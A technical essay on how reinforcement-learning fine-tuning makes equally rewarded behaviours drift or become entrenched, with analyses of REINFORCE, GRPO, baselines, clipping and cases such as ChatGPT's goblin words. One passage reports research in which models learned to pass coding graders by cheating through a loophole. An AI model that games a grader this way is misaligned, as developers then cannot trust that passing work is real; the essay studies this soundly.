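In a softmax policy trained with REINFORCE, the pushes toward A and B also balance on average, but the policy behaves differently near certainty. Suppose the probability of A has reached 99%. In Bush and Mosteller's model with a learning rate of 0.2, a single B would lower it to 79%. In the softmax example with a step size of 0.5, a single B lowers it only to 97.4%, and another A raises it to 99.01%. Both softmax updates are small, so the run stays near certainty for a long time.

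*Small steps no more* (2025) attributes the slow approach to certainty to the same shrinking push of 1 − p that slowed repeated fine-tuning. Even if the program sampled A on every update, the probability left for everything else would shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. After a thousand As in a row, the two-output model would still write B about once in a thousand times. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, the model is certain to write B again eventually.

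A run with equal rewards therefore never settles permanently. A's lead in the logits doesn't rise or fall on average, and no update in the example can change it by more than 1. A standard theorem implies that such a lead either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. It can't converge, because at any finite lead the model keeps writing both outputs and each one moves the lead. So the model alternates between long stretches of writing almost nothing but A and long stretches of writing almost nothing but B. A developer who stopped training during one of these stretches would reasonably think that the model had formed a fixed habit.

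Published theorems mostly don't cover this case. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that a continuous-time version of policy gradient finds the best action at any constant learning rate, but only if no two actions tie. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty collapse onto a single action. Its proof relies on more probable actions gaining more on average, which can happen when some other action fails but not when every action earns the same reward.

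### Batch size, learning rate and genetic drift

Biologists call the same process neutral genetic drift. Suppose a population carries two variants of a gene and neither affects survival. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance, so the variants' frequencies change randomly from one generation to the next until one variant has taken over. Each variant's probability of taking over equals its starting frequency, as in Bush and Mosteller's model.

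Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, compared an equation for a two-action policy with the population geneticist Motoo Kimura's equation for two variants. The difference in reward takes the place of natural selection, so equal rewards remove the selection term, leaving the other terms. Kimura's random term contains 1/(2N), where N is the population size, so small populations drift faster. In the policy's equation, the learning rate controls the speed of drift. The policy's equation also has a term resembling mutation, which pushes the policy away from certainty, much as softmax lowered A's average probability from 0.6 to 0.595. They used the natural gradient (a rescaled version of the update) and random variation in the rewards, so their exact terms do not carry over to plain REINFORCE.

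Under Bush and Mosteller's rule, the variance of one trial is the square of the learning rate times p(1 − p), while the variance of one generation in a population of size N is p(1 − p)/N. A learning rate of 0.02 therefore produces about as much drift per trial as a population of 2,500 does per generation.

The match is closest when a developer repeatedly refits a model to its own output. Suppose the model writes ten outputs, the developer trains it until its probabilities match their proportions, and the model writes ten more. Each batch is a generation of ten individuals. If a batch contains no B, the next model cannot write B, and B never comes back. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) studies this kind of loop in a broad family of statistical models and finds the same pattern. The average does not move, but individual runs can end in states they cannot leave, and the chance of ending in a given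 state depends on where the run started. p(1 − p) halves in about seven rounds with batches of ten and in about 690 with batches of a thousand.

In REINFORCE, averaging the gradient over a batch of K samples divides the variance of each update by K, and halving the step size divides it by four. In the two-output example, a typical update based on one sample changes A's lead by about 0.49. With 64 samples, a typical update changes it by about 0.06, and 64 such updates produce as much wandering as one update based on a single sample.

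Halving the step size helps less than this suggests, because the model then needs about twice as many updates to learn what the reward teaches. For a given amount of useful learning, drift is therefore roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. A large batch and a small step should keep the probability of a neutral phrase fairly close to its starting value, at least if the phrase is common enough to appear in most batches.

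Developers also usually lower the step size towards the end of training, which can stop the drift towards a single output partway. The proportional rule from Thorndike's line-drawing example has a similar effect, because each new line matters less as a person draws more. If everyone starts with strengths of 6 and 4, each person's share of short lines settles at a different value. The shares average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and nobody ends up drawing only one length.

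### A style preference that comes from sampling

Drift can also start from a policy with no preference. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a small softmax model with two possible answers, each of which six tokens express in different styles, as "4" and "four" do. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and the model starts with no preference among the tokens.

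If the program computes the exact policy gradient by summing over all twelve tokens instead of sampling, the six correct tokens always get identical updates. Liang and colleagues prove that the model then never develops a style preference, no matter how long it trains. With SFT, the model does learn a style preference if its teacher has one.

Sampling breaks the symmetry between the right tokens. When the program samples one right token and uses REINFORCE without a baseline, that token's style weights change by 5/6 of the step size times the prompt's vector. The style weights of the other five right tokens each change by 1/6 of the same quantity in the opposite direction. At first, each of the six is equally likely to be sampled, so the average change is zero. But every rewarded sample leaves some right tokens more likely than others, and the program draws the next sample from those unequal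 probabilities.

From that point, the average change need not be zero either. Later updates follow, on average, the exact gradient of the uneven policy. While the model still gives some wrong answers, that gradient can favour the right token that is already more likely, so only the first small difference has to come from chance.

Averaging over K sampled tokens per prompt divides the variance of the first step by K. Liang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 1,024 with a step size of about 0.121, training the model on eight tasks in turn. They ran the experiment 50 times with 25 prompts per task, and 10 times with each update averaged over 10,000 prompts. In both versions, sampling more tokens brought the results closer to those of the exact gradient. They measured how much the model forgot of earlier tasks, not how strongly it preferred one style, so the evidence that sampling creates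 a preference is the algebra, which is exact for this model. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in a language model, which writes long answers with shared weights.

### Committing to the wrong action

If sampling can strengthen an output that is no better than the alternatives, it may also strengthen one that is worse. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beyond variance reduction* with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and a baseline of −1. Both actions have a positive advantage, 2 for the good one and 1 for the bad one, so every update strengthens whichever action the policy just took. The researchers ran 100 trials of 200 updates at each of three step sizes. The policy ended up on the bad action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

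For a softmax policy, the natural gradient divides the update to the sampled action by that action's probability. Updates then no longer shrink towards zero with 1 − p as the policy nears certainty, so it can lock in to one output even when all rewards are equal. In the example with two outputs, A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 1 and the step size is 0.5. Sampling A raises its logit's lead over B's by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and sampling B lowers it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the average change is still zero. But each further A adds at least 0.5 to the lead, so B's probability falls exponentially over a run of A's. Multiplying the probabilities along such a run gives about a 33% chance that the policy only ever writes A. The chance that it only ever writes B is about 18%, whereas both chances are zero under plain REINFORCE.

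In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) measure this difference with the committal rate, which describes how fast the probability of all other actions would vanish if the program sampled the same action forever. The rate is 1 if that probability shrinks like 1/t, as with plain softmax REINFORCE, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially, as with the natural gradient. They prove that a method with a rate above 1 for any inferior action cannot be sure of finding the best action, because a long enough run of unlucky samples may permanently rule out the alternatives. However, a method that commits slowly also approaches the best action slowly. Chung and colleagues found that even plain REINFORCE can remain stuck near a bad action for a long time when the baseline is too low, although in theory it will eventually leave.

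The baseline can affect premature commitment even when the variance of the updates stays the same. Chung and colleagues gave a policy three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and started it with 88% of its probability on the worst one. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimises the variance of the updates, so the variance was the same for both. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, some settled on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline reinforces whatever the policy tries first, including mediocre actions that a high baseline would make it less likely to repeat.

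They saw a similar effect in a simulated building of four rooms on a ten-by-ten grid, where the best of three goals was in the furthest room. With the lowest baseline, the policy quickly lost its variety and got stuck on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the policy stayed more varied and earned more reward, though it did not fully converge on the best route.

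It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The proofs concern a handful of actions with fixed rewards, and Mei and colleagues assume that one action is strictly best. They point out that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient, which may help explain why its results vary so much between random seeds. But PPO also limits the size of each update and uses a critic, and the simple model includes neither feature.

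The baseline is probably the more useful part of the comparison. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) argues that a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward helps mainly by making the policy slower to settle on particular actions, and less by reducing variance. GRPO's group average estimates that expected reward, so a mediocre behaviour cannot grow stronger merely because the policy tried it first.

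## When several behaviours earn the same reward

Few training questions give every answer the same reward, but a chatbot can usually reach the right answer in several ways and miss it in many more. Suppose it solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, solves it by trial and error 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and wrong answers earn 0. If each of the three options has its own logit, the average update still widens algebra's lead over trial and error.

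That update changes each logit by the step size times the option's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.5, so both methods have an advantage of 0.5 and failure has one of −0.5. At a step size of 1, algebra's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the logit for trial and error rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and failure's falls by 0.25. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits, which gives

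change in log(p₁/p₂) = step size × shared advantage × (p₁ − p₂)

Here the change is 0.05, so the ratio of algebra to trial and error rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^0.05, or about 1.58. The new probabilities are 36%, 23% and 41%. Trial and error has also become more common, but by a smaller factor than algebra.

When every output earns the same reward, one output's lead over another doesn't change on average, because the common output is reinforced more often but the rare one is reinforced more strongly each time. If the three possible outcomes are algebra, trial and error, and failure, this balance depends on rewarding failures too. Rewarding a failure would raise its logit and lower the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit for algebra, the more common method, would fall more than the one for trial and error. When failures earn nothing, these reductions don't happen, and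 algebra's lead over trial and error grows on average.

| Answer sampled | Chance | Change in algebra's lead if every answer earns 1 | Change if only right answers earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Trial and error | 0.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Failure | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.05 |

The table uses plain REINFORCE without a baseline, which would change the individual entries but not the averages.

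### How far the lead grows

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for training in very small steps. As long as at least one option earns less reward than the best ones, the probability of every inferior option falls towards zero, and the ratio of a more common best option's probability to a rarer one's keeps rising.

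The proof replaces each logit with e raised to the power of minus that logit. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, algebra starts at 1/0.3 = 3.33 and trial and error at 1/0.2 = 5. Training lowers both numbers, but the difference between them stays at 1.67 because the two methods earn the same reward. The ratio between them therefore grows as they shrink. When algebra has fallen to 2, trial and error has fallen to 3.67, and algebra is 3.67/2 = 1.83 times as common, up from 1.5 times at the start.

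Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the rarer method keeps some share in the end, but its share falls to zero. The average update never changes the sum of the logits, and failure's logit falls without limit, so the sum of the two methods' logits must rise without limit. At least one of the two shrinking numbers must therefore approach zero. Only algebra's can, since the other is always 1.67 larger, so the ratio between them grows without limit.

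The takeover is slow, though, and most of it happens after the chatbot has nearly stopped making mistakes.

| Answers that are right | Algebra | Trial and error | Ratio | Updates at a step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 | about 90 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 | about 650 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 | about 5,600 |

A developer who stopped training at 90% would see a mild preference for algebra, while one who continued for thousands more updates would see something like a fixed habit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how quickly the policy moves through this table, but on average it doesn't change the path it takes, because for a single question it scales all three pushes by the same amount.

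### Why the parameterisation matters

The result depends on the parameterisation, meaning how the weights determine the probabilities and how the update moves them. The natural gradient rescales the average update so that each logit rises by the step size times its reward, apart from a constant that softmax ignores. At a step size of 1, the logits for both methods rise by 1 and the logit for failure stays the same. The probabilities become 44%, 29% and 27%, and the ratio between the two methods is still exactly 1.5. As Barzdukas and colleagues point out, this update is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its advantage, so two equally fit types grow at the same rate however many of each there are.

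Bush and Mosteller's rule for rats behaves the same way on average. With a learning rate of 0.2, one trial raises algebra from 30% to an average of 33% and trial and error from 20% to an average of 22%, an increase of a tenth in each case. So two learning rules that strengthen whatever earned a reward give the more common response no relative advantage, while softmax with the plain gradient gives it one.

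Even with softmax and the plain gradient, the answer depends on when the model chooses between the methods, because a language model produces its answer in steps. Suppose the chatbot first either reads the question carefully, which always leads to a right answer, or skims it, which always leads to a wrong one, each half the time. After careful reading, it uses algebra 60% of the time and trial and error 40%. The overall probabilities are again 30% for algebra, 20% for trial and error and 50% for a wrong answer. But the chatbot now chooses between the methods only after careful reading, when both earn 1, so the average push on that choice is zero. If the two choices use separate logits, training makes careful reading more likely and leaves the ratio of algebra to trial and error at 1.5.

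The two choices share weights in a real network, so neither version of the example is exact. Still, a method the model chooses as an alternative to failing should behave more like the three-option menu, and a detail it adds once success is assured should behave more like the two-stage example.

These figures are averages. In the menu example, with the average reward as the baseline, a single sampled answer changes algebra's lead by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Averaging over 64 answers reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04, but roughly one update in eight still moves the lead in the direction opposite to the average change. If the two methods start equally likely, which one gets the early lead is random, as it was with the styles in Liang's model.

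Training runs that start from the same model can diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The model chose its own rewards, and the request for a score had two wordings, each used in 30 runs. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen, while the trained ones claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. This shows that sampling can have large effects, but the rewards also changed as the runs diverged, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens when behaviours earn the same reward.

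### Looking for the effect in language models

A clean test would take several copies of a language model that use two equally good methods in different proportions, and track those proportions through RL. One experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close, though they designed it for another purpose. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions that each began with a year. The answers came from three invented characters, each of whom answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The character with the 2024 cutoff supplied 80% of the examples, the one with the 2025 cutoff 15% and the one with the 2026 cutoff 5%. Each answer named its character, so it was easy to track which one the model chose.

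They then ran GRPO on questions from 2025, rewarding only correct answers. The 2024 character refuses these questions, and the other two answer them correctly. The setup is therefore the same as in the example of algebra, trial and error, and failure, with the two rewarded behaviours starting at a ratio of three to one. After training, the 2025 character gave 81% of the answers.

The 81% figure fits both accounts. If the 2024 character had disappeared and the other two had kept their ratio, the 2025 character would have 75%. The softmax formula also gives 81% when the 2026 character has 7% and the 2024 character still has 12%. The predictions would diverge with further training, since softmax would give the 2025 character over 96% by the time only 1% of answers were refusals. A longer run with several starting ratios could distinguish the two accounts.

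A more natural tie occurs in programming problems with a loophole, where an honest solution and a cheat can both pass the grader. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on such problems with two Qwen models. They sorted answers into correct, cheating and other, and noted the first training step at which at least half the answers cheated. Some models that cheated more at the start took substantially longer to reach that point than models that cheated less, so the initial frequency of cheating did not alone determine when they reached it.

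This is compatible with the softmax result, in which the cheat's frequency matters relative to that of the honest solution. A model that cheats 10% of the time and solves 40% of problems honestly should move towards honesty at first, while one that cheats 5% of the time and solves 2% should move towards cheating. Cheats may also work on problems that the model can't solve, where they earn more reward than honest attempts. But the finding does mean that a behaviour's starting frequency isn't enough to forecast what will happen to it. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made cheating worse, and sampling more answers per problem made it start sooner.

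Luck also affected the onset. When Deng and colleagues predicted a training recipe's typical onset from five real runs of that recipe, they were off by 23.5% on average. A simulator that tracked only how often each kind of answer occurred on each problem, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, was off by 11.3%.

### When the better behaviour is rare

Frequency can outweigh a modest difference in reward. Suppose algebra, at 30%, gives the right number only four times in five, while trial and error always works but the chatbot uses it only 5% of the time. The average reward is 0.29. Algebra's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.15 and the other by 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.04, so the worse method gains on the better one. Much later, when algebra is at 93%, trial and error still at 5% and other failures at 2%, the pushes are 0.006 and 0.010, and the better method finally starts to catch up. The theorem guarantees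 that it wins in the end, but a developer may well stop before then. (Under the natural gradient it would gain from the first update.)

When training relies on sampled behaviour, a rare method may never be tried. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that makes this easy to measure. A player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. In most games, the key opens the chest on 80% of tries. In the others, the lock has changed, so the key never works but a hammer does. A failed try with the key looks the same in both cases. If the lock has changed in 5% of games, the chance that it has changed in the current game is 21% after one failed try and 57% after two, which makes the hammer the better choice after the second failure.

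They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a player who switched tools with those probabilities, then trained them further with GRPO. Most winning games involve the key, so a learner that only strengthened its most frequently rewarded action should have kept using it. After one failure, the models did choose the hammer less often, 10% of the time instead of 22%, but after two failures they chose it more often, 77% instead of 56%. RL had moved them towards the better choice in each situation, even when the other choice was more practised.

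When the original games rarely showed the switch, with the hammer appearing in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to use the hammer. RL reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The models kept winning with the key, and the hammer almost never appeared in an answer that could earn it credit.

Near that boundary, models tended to learn to switch tools on all nine obstacles or on none. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with switching learned on none, 53 on all nine and 19 on some. In one successful run, the model never tried the new tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had strengthened a general tendency to change tools after repeated failure, which carried over to cases the model had never practised.

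Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups of attempts in which at least one would use the rare action and win. Runs with about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch, those with about 35 had a 50% chance, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance. Counting individual successes predicted the outcome less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but one of ten did with groups of 256.

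Repeating the problems helped a great deal. One run in ten succeeded when the program showed 400 problems once each, and all ten succeeded when it showed each problem eight times. With four to eight times the usual training budget, 15 of 20 runs that had looked hopeless also succeeded, close to the predicted 15.1. Repetition therefore matters here because it gives the network more chances to succeed. Thorndike came to a similar view, that a response mainly has to occur so that its consequences can act on it.

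### Traits that ride along with success

Algebra has a positive advantage because it earns more reward than the average across all answers, including the failures. The kettle phrase has no such advantage if it appears equally often in right and wrong answers.

One formula covers both cases. Let a trait appear in a share π of answers, and let g be the gap between the average reward of answers with the trait and answers without it, measured in GRPO's standard deviations. If the policy has one logit for using the trait and one for leaving it out, the average update is

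change in log-odds = 2 × step size × g × π × (1 − π)

When g is zero, the trait's frequency drifts but stays the same on average. A positive g makes the trait more common, and a negative g makes it rarer. In this formula, the trait's current frequency affects only the speed of the change, through the factor π(1 − π). The change is fastest when the trait appears in half the answers and very slow when it is rare or nearly universal.

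Algebra's reward is compared with the average for everything else the chatbot does. Algebra answers always earn 1, and the rest earn 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 on average, so the gap is large. The gap for trial and error is also large. Both methods earn the same reward, but each earns more than its average alternative. This is why training can favour the more common of two equally successful methods while leaving the frequency of a neutral phrase unchanged.

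A small correlation with reward is enough to change how often a useless trait appears. Suppose half the answers are right, and the phrase appears in 12% of the right ones and 8% of the wrong ones. Answers with the phrase are then right 60% of the time, and answers without it 49% of the time. Under the formula, one update with a step size of 1 raises the phrase's frequency from 10% to about 10.4%. Over hundreds of updates, the phrase could become conspicuously common, and someone reading the logs would find that answers containing it really are right more often.

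This probably overstates the danger for a phrase written at the end. If the kettle phrase is more common in right answers only because it tends to follow algebra, then adding it after the algebra doesn't change the reward, and the average push at that point is zero. The phrase still becomes more common as algebra does. Its overall rate would rise from 10% to 12% if every answer ended up right and 12% of right answers still contained it. A neutral gene can spread in a similar way because it sits next to a useful one, which population geneticists call hitchhiking.

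Apollo Research, with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, wants to measure such pressures in real training runs. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they report testing it across several RL pipelines. The variety of training tasks probably matters too. If a developer divides training equally among a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them can be reinforced by 1% of the answers, while a strategy that works on all of them can be reinforced by every answer.

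The same reasoning should apply to a useless trait that is slightly correlated with success. If the correlation holds on only one kind of task, training on the other 99 neither strengthens nor weakens the trait on average. But if a quirk of the grader creates the same correlation on all 100, the effects add up.

### Pigeons and accidental reward

In 1948 B. F. Skinner put eight hungry pigeons in cages where food arrived at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six developed a noticeable routine. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that the food strengthened whatever movement each bird happened to be making when it came, so the bird was more likely to be making that movement when food came again. He compared the result to superstition.

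On this account, every response earned the pigeons the same reward. A movement that is common at the start is most likely to coincide with food, but a rare one can do so by chance instead, so different birds should end up with different rituals.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did second by second. Nearly all of them pecked shortly before the food was due, which is hard to explain as a series of separate accidents. More varied movements, such as turning, came mostly earlier in the interval, when food was not about to arrive and strengthen them. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that much of the behaviour came from pigeons' natural response to expecting food. Skinner's explanation may still describe some animals some of the time, but his demonstration is weak evidence for it.

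GRPO can produce accidents of the kind Skinner described, because in its usual form it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Right answers that contain the kettle phrase therefore make it more likely, and wrong ones make it less likely. If six of the 64 answers in a batch contain the phrase, and each has an even chance of being right, at least five of the six will be right in about one batch in nine, and at least five will be wrong equally often. Crediting the whole answer makes a neutral phrase drift faster than it would if GRPO credited only the tokens that mattered.

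A lasting correlation with reward strengthens a behaviour more than a run of chance rewards does. In the main experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a character called Alice answered questions tagged A and refused those tagged B, and a character called Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions, regardless of the name the model used. The model soon introduced itself as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the tag.

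Another version identified the two characters by the language of their reasoning. One reasoned in English and answered only A questions, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions. RL on B questions rewarded only the final answer, but it raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%. On A questions, which were not part of RL, the share of Chinese reasoning also rose, from 40% to 95%, and correct answers fell from 55% to 11%. Reasoning in Chinese did not help on A questions, but the model carried it over from B questions, where it had accompanied correct answers.

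The experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues show that a trait that doesn't itself affect the grader's score can become completely dominant if it reliably accompanies a better score, and that it can spread to prompts where it does harm. The researchers built these links into the model on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often such links arise by themselves.

### What rewarded the goblins and what copied them

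The goblins in ChatGPT are the best-documented case of this kind outside the laboratory. Nobody intended to reward them, but they were not accidental in Skinner's sense, because the Nerdy reward signal tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words than to other answers to the same problems. This means g in the formula was positive under the Nerdy prompt. According to OpenAI, that prompt accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the prompt as without it.

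The reward alone explains the growth in goblins under the Nerdy prompt. Because it applied only to Nerdy answers, it does not directly explain the goblins elsewhere, which OpenAI attributes to transfer. The spread of Chinese reasoning to A questions shows that RL can produce this kind of transfer through shared weights, without anyone copying outputs into a dataset.

Reusing outputs in SFT has a different effect. Training a model on its own fresh, unfiltered answers changes nothing on average, so reused outputs can make goblins more common only if they contain more goblins than the model being trained would write in that context. The two likely causes are that the outputs come from a model RL has already changed, while training starts from an earlier or new model, or that they were generated with the Nerdy prompt, while training omits it.

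An example with invented numbers illustrates the second effect. Suppose 20% of Nerdy answers and 2% of ordinary ones mention a goblin, and a developer builds an SFT dataset with one Nerdy answer for every nine ordinary ones, leaving out the prompts that set the personality. Then 3.8% of the dataset mentions a goblin. A model that matches this rate will mention goblins almost twice as often as the ordinary answers did, and training on the same dataset again won't raise the average above 3.8%. The habit will keep growing only if RL rewards it again or somebody selects the text again.

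Copying is therefore a good explanation for how a verbal habit passes from one model to the next, but a poor one for how the habit first became common. GPT-5.5 is consistent with this, since it used the creature words without ever having the Nerdy personality. The audit also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Later events do not separate the effects of the two causes either. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but this also removed the prompt that elicited them, so the drop is little evidence about the weights. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI traced the problem, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to keep the creatures out. For training, it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the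 data. Doing both was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but to measure how much each cause had contributed, OpenAI would have had to train one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered.

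## Random rewards and rewards for agreeing with oneself

A coin toss gives two behaviours the same expected reward, just as a constant reward does. If the kettle chatbot's grading program ignored the answers and tossed a coin for each one, the average update would be zero. Individual updates would not be zero, because GRPO gives the heads and tails in each group advantages of opposite sign. The kettle phrase should therefore drift, spreading in some runs and fading in others. But in a 2025 experiment, random rewards moved a model's behaviour a long way, and in the same direction across runs.

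### A coin toss that raised a test score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with no KL penalty. (This is Rulin Shao, not Zhihong Shao, who led *DeepSeekMath*.) Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The runs differed only in the rule for giving rewards.

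| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model also eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the chance of a random reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1% instead of 50%. When the chance was zero, it learned nothing, because every advantage was zero.

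Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, often followed by output the model had made up, since it could not run code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to 95.6% as the model's score also rose. The rewards did not favour code, so this looks very much like a habit that grew because it was already common.

Writing code happened to be a good habit, since before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those two figures had stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would have risen to about 59.5%, roughly half the actual gain. The model could also get much of the gain without training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model scored 64.4%. When they put meaningless placeholder Latin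 in the prompt, it scored 68.8%, only two points below the model trained on random rewards.

The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Strengthening common behaviour would not help that model. We therefore can't use test scores alone to judge whether random rewards strengthen common behaviour in general, since scores rise only if the common behaviour is useful.

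### How clipping could favour common tokens

Shao and colleagues first offered an explanation based on clipping as a hypothesis, and their revised abstract of February 2026 presents it as the cause. GRPO, like PPO, uses clipping to limit changes when a program makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, the program divides the new probability by the old one. With a clip range of 0.2, it stops pushing the probability up once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

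If the advantage is positive, the program raises the token's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it lowers the probability until the ratio reaches 0.8. It never blocks an update that moves the probability back towards its old value. Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally large on average, which gives three cases.

| New probability ÷ old probability | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average push |
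|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises it | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Raises it | Lowers it | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers it | Down |

Clipping pulls each token back towards the range from 0.8 to 1.2 times its old probability. This favours common tokens because their probability can't rise above that range. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the ceiling is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the floor is 0.68. Clipping can therefore help this token recover from a fall but can never undo a rise. A token that started at 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024 and a floor of 0.016, and a few updates could carry it past either.

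The range is also slightly lopsided for a rare token. Updates act on logits, and the token with probability 0.02 reaches its ceiling when its log-odds rise by 0.19 but reaches its floor only when they fall by 0.23. Equally large random movements up and down will therefore hit the ceiling a little more often, so the average update to a rare token is slightly downward. Over many batches, these small differences could move probability from rare tokens to common ones even though the rewards contain no information.

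Clipping cannot act on the first update after sampling, because the new and old policies are still identical and every ratio is 1. Shao and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 sampled answers into eight updates of 128, so clipping could act on the last seven. The original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round of sampling, so clipping could not have biased them in this way.

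To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues stopped clipping from taking effect in three ways. They deleted it from the code, or they left it in place but made only one update per round, so it never took effect, either by using all 1,024 answers at once or by sampling only 128. None of the three setups improved the model on average, and its use of code did not rise steadily as it had with clipping. The average probability of the sampled tokens, which had risen with clipping, stayed roughly level.

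Individual runs differed considerably, however. With clipping removed and eight updates per round, some runs reached high accuracy and others got worse, as we would expect from drift. The runs with one update per round were much steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates. This gave them less opportunity to drift or learn, so they are a weaker test of clipping than they first appear.

### Was the model remembering the test?

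Some of the reported gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers understated their models' starting scores. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, random rewards would have added only about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Qwen had evidently seen much of the MATH-500 benchmark in its training text, a problem known as benchmark contamination. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. On LiveMathBench,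 which came out after the model, it completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers ruined its performance. Shao and colleagues had already found some evidence of this, since their gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models were released.

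Wu and colleagues still use clipping to explain how the model retrieved its memories. The tokens of a memorised answer tend to have a high probability, so clipping can preserve increases in that probability but not reverse them. In a calculation the model has never seen, a typical token might have a probability of 0.5 and a clipping range from 0.4 to 0.6, and random rewards mostly move the probability around within that range. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

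Contamination is a good reason to distrust the 21.4 points, but it matters less for the question of repetition. The model already tended to produce both memorised answers and Python code, and training could have strengthened either. The growth in code also doesn't depend on the test answers, because Shao and colleagues measured it by counting responses that contained the word "python".

### Less variety without better answers

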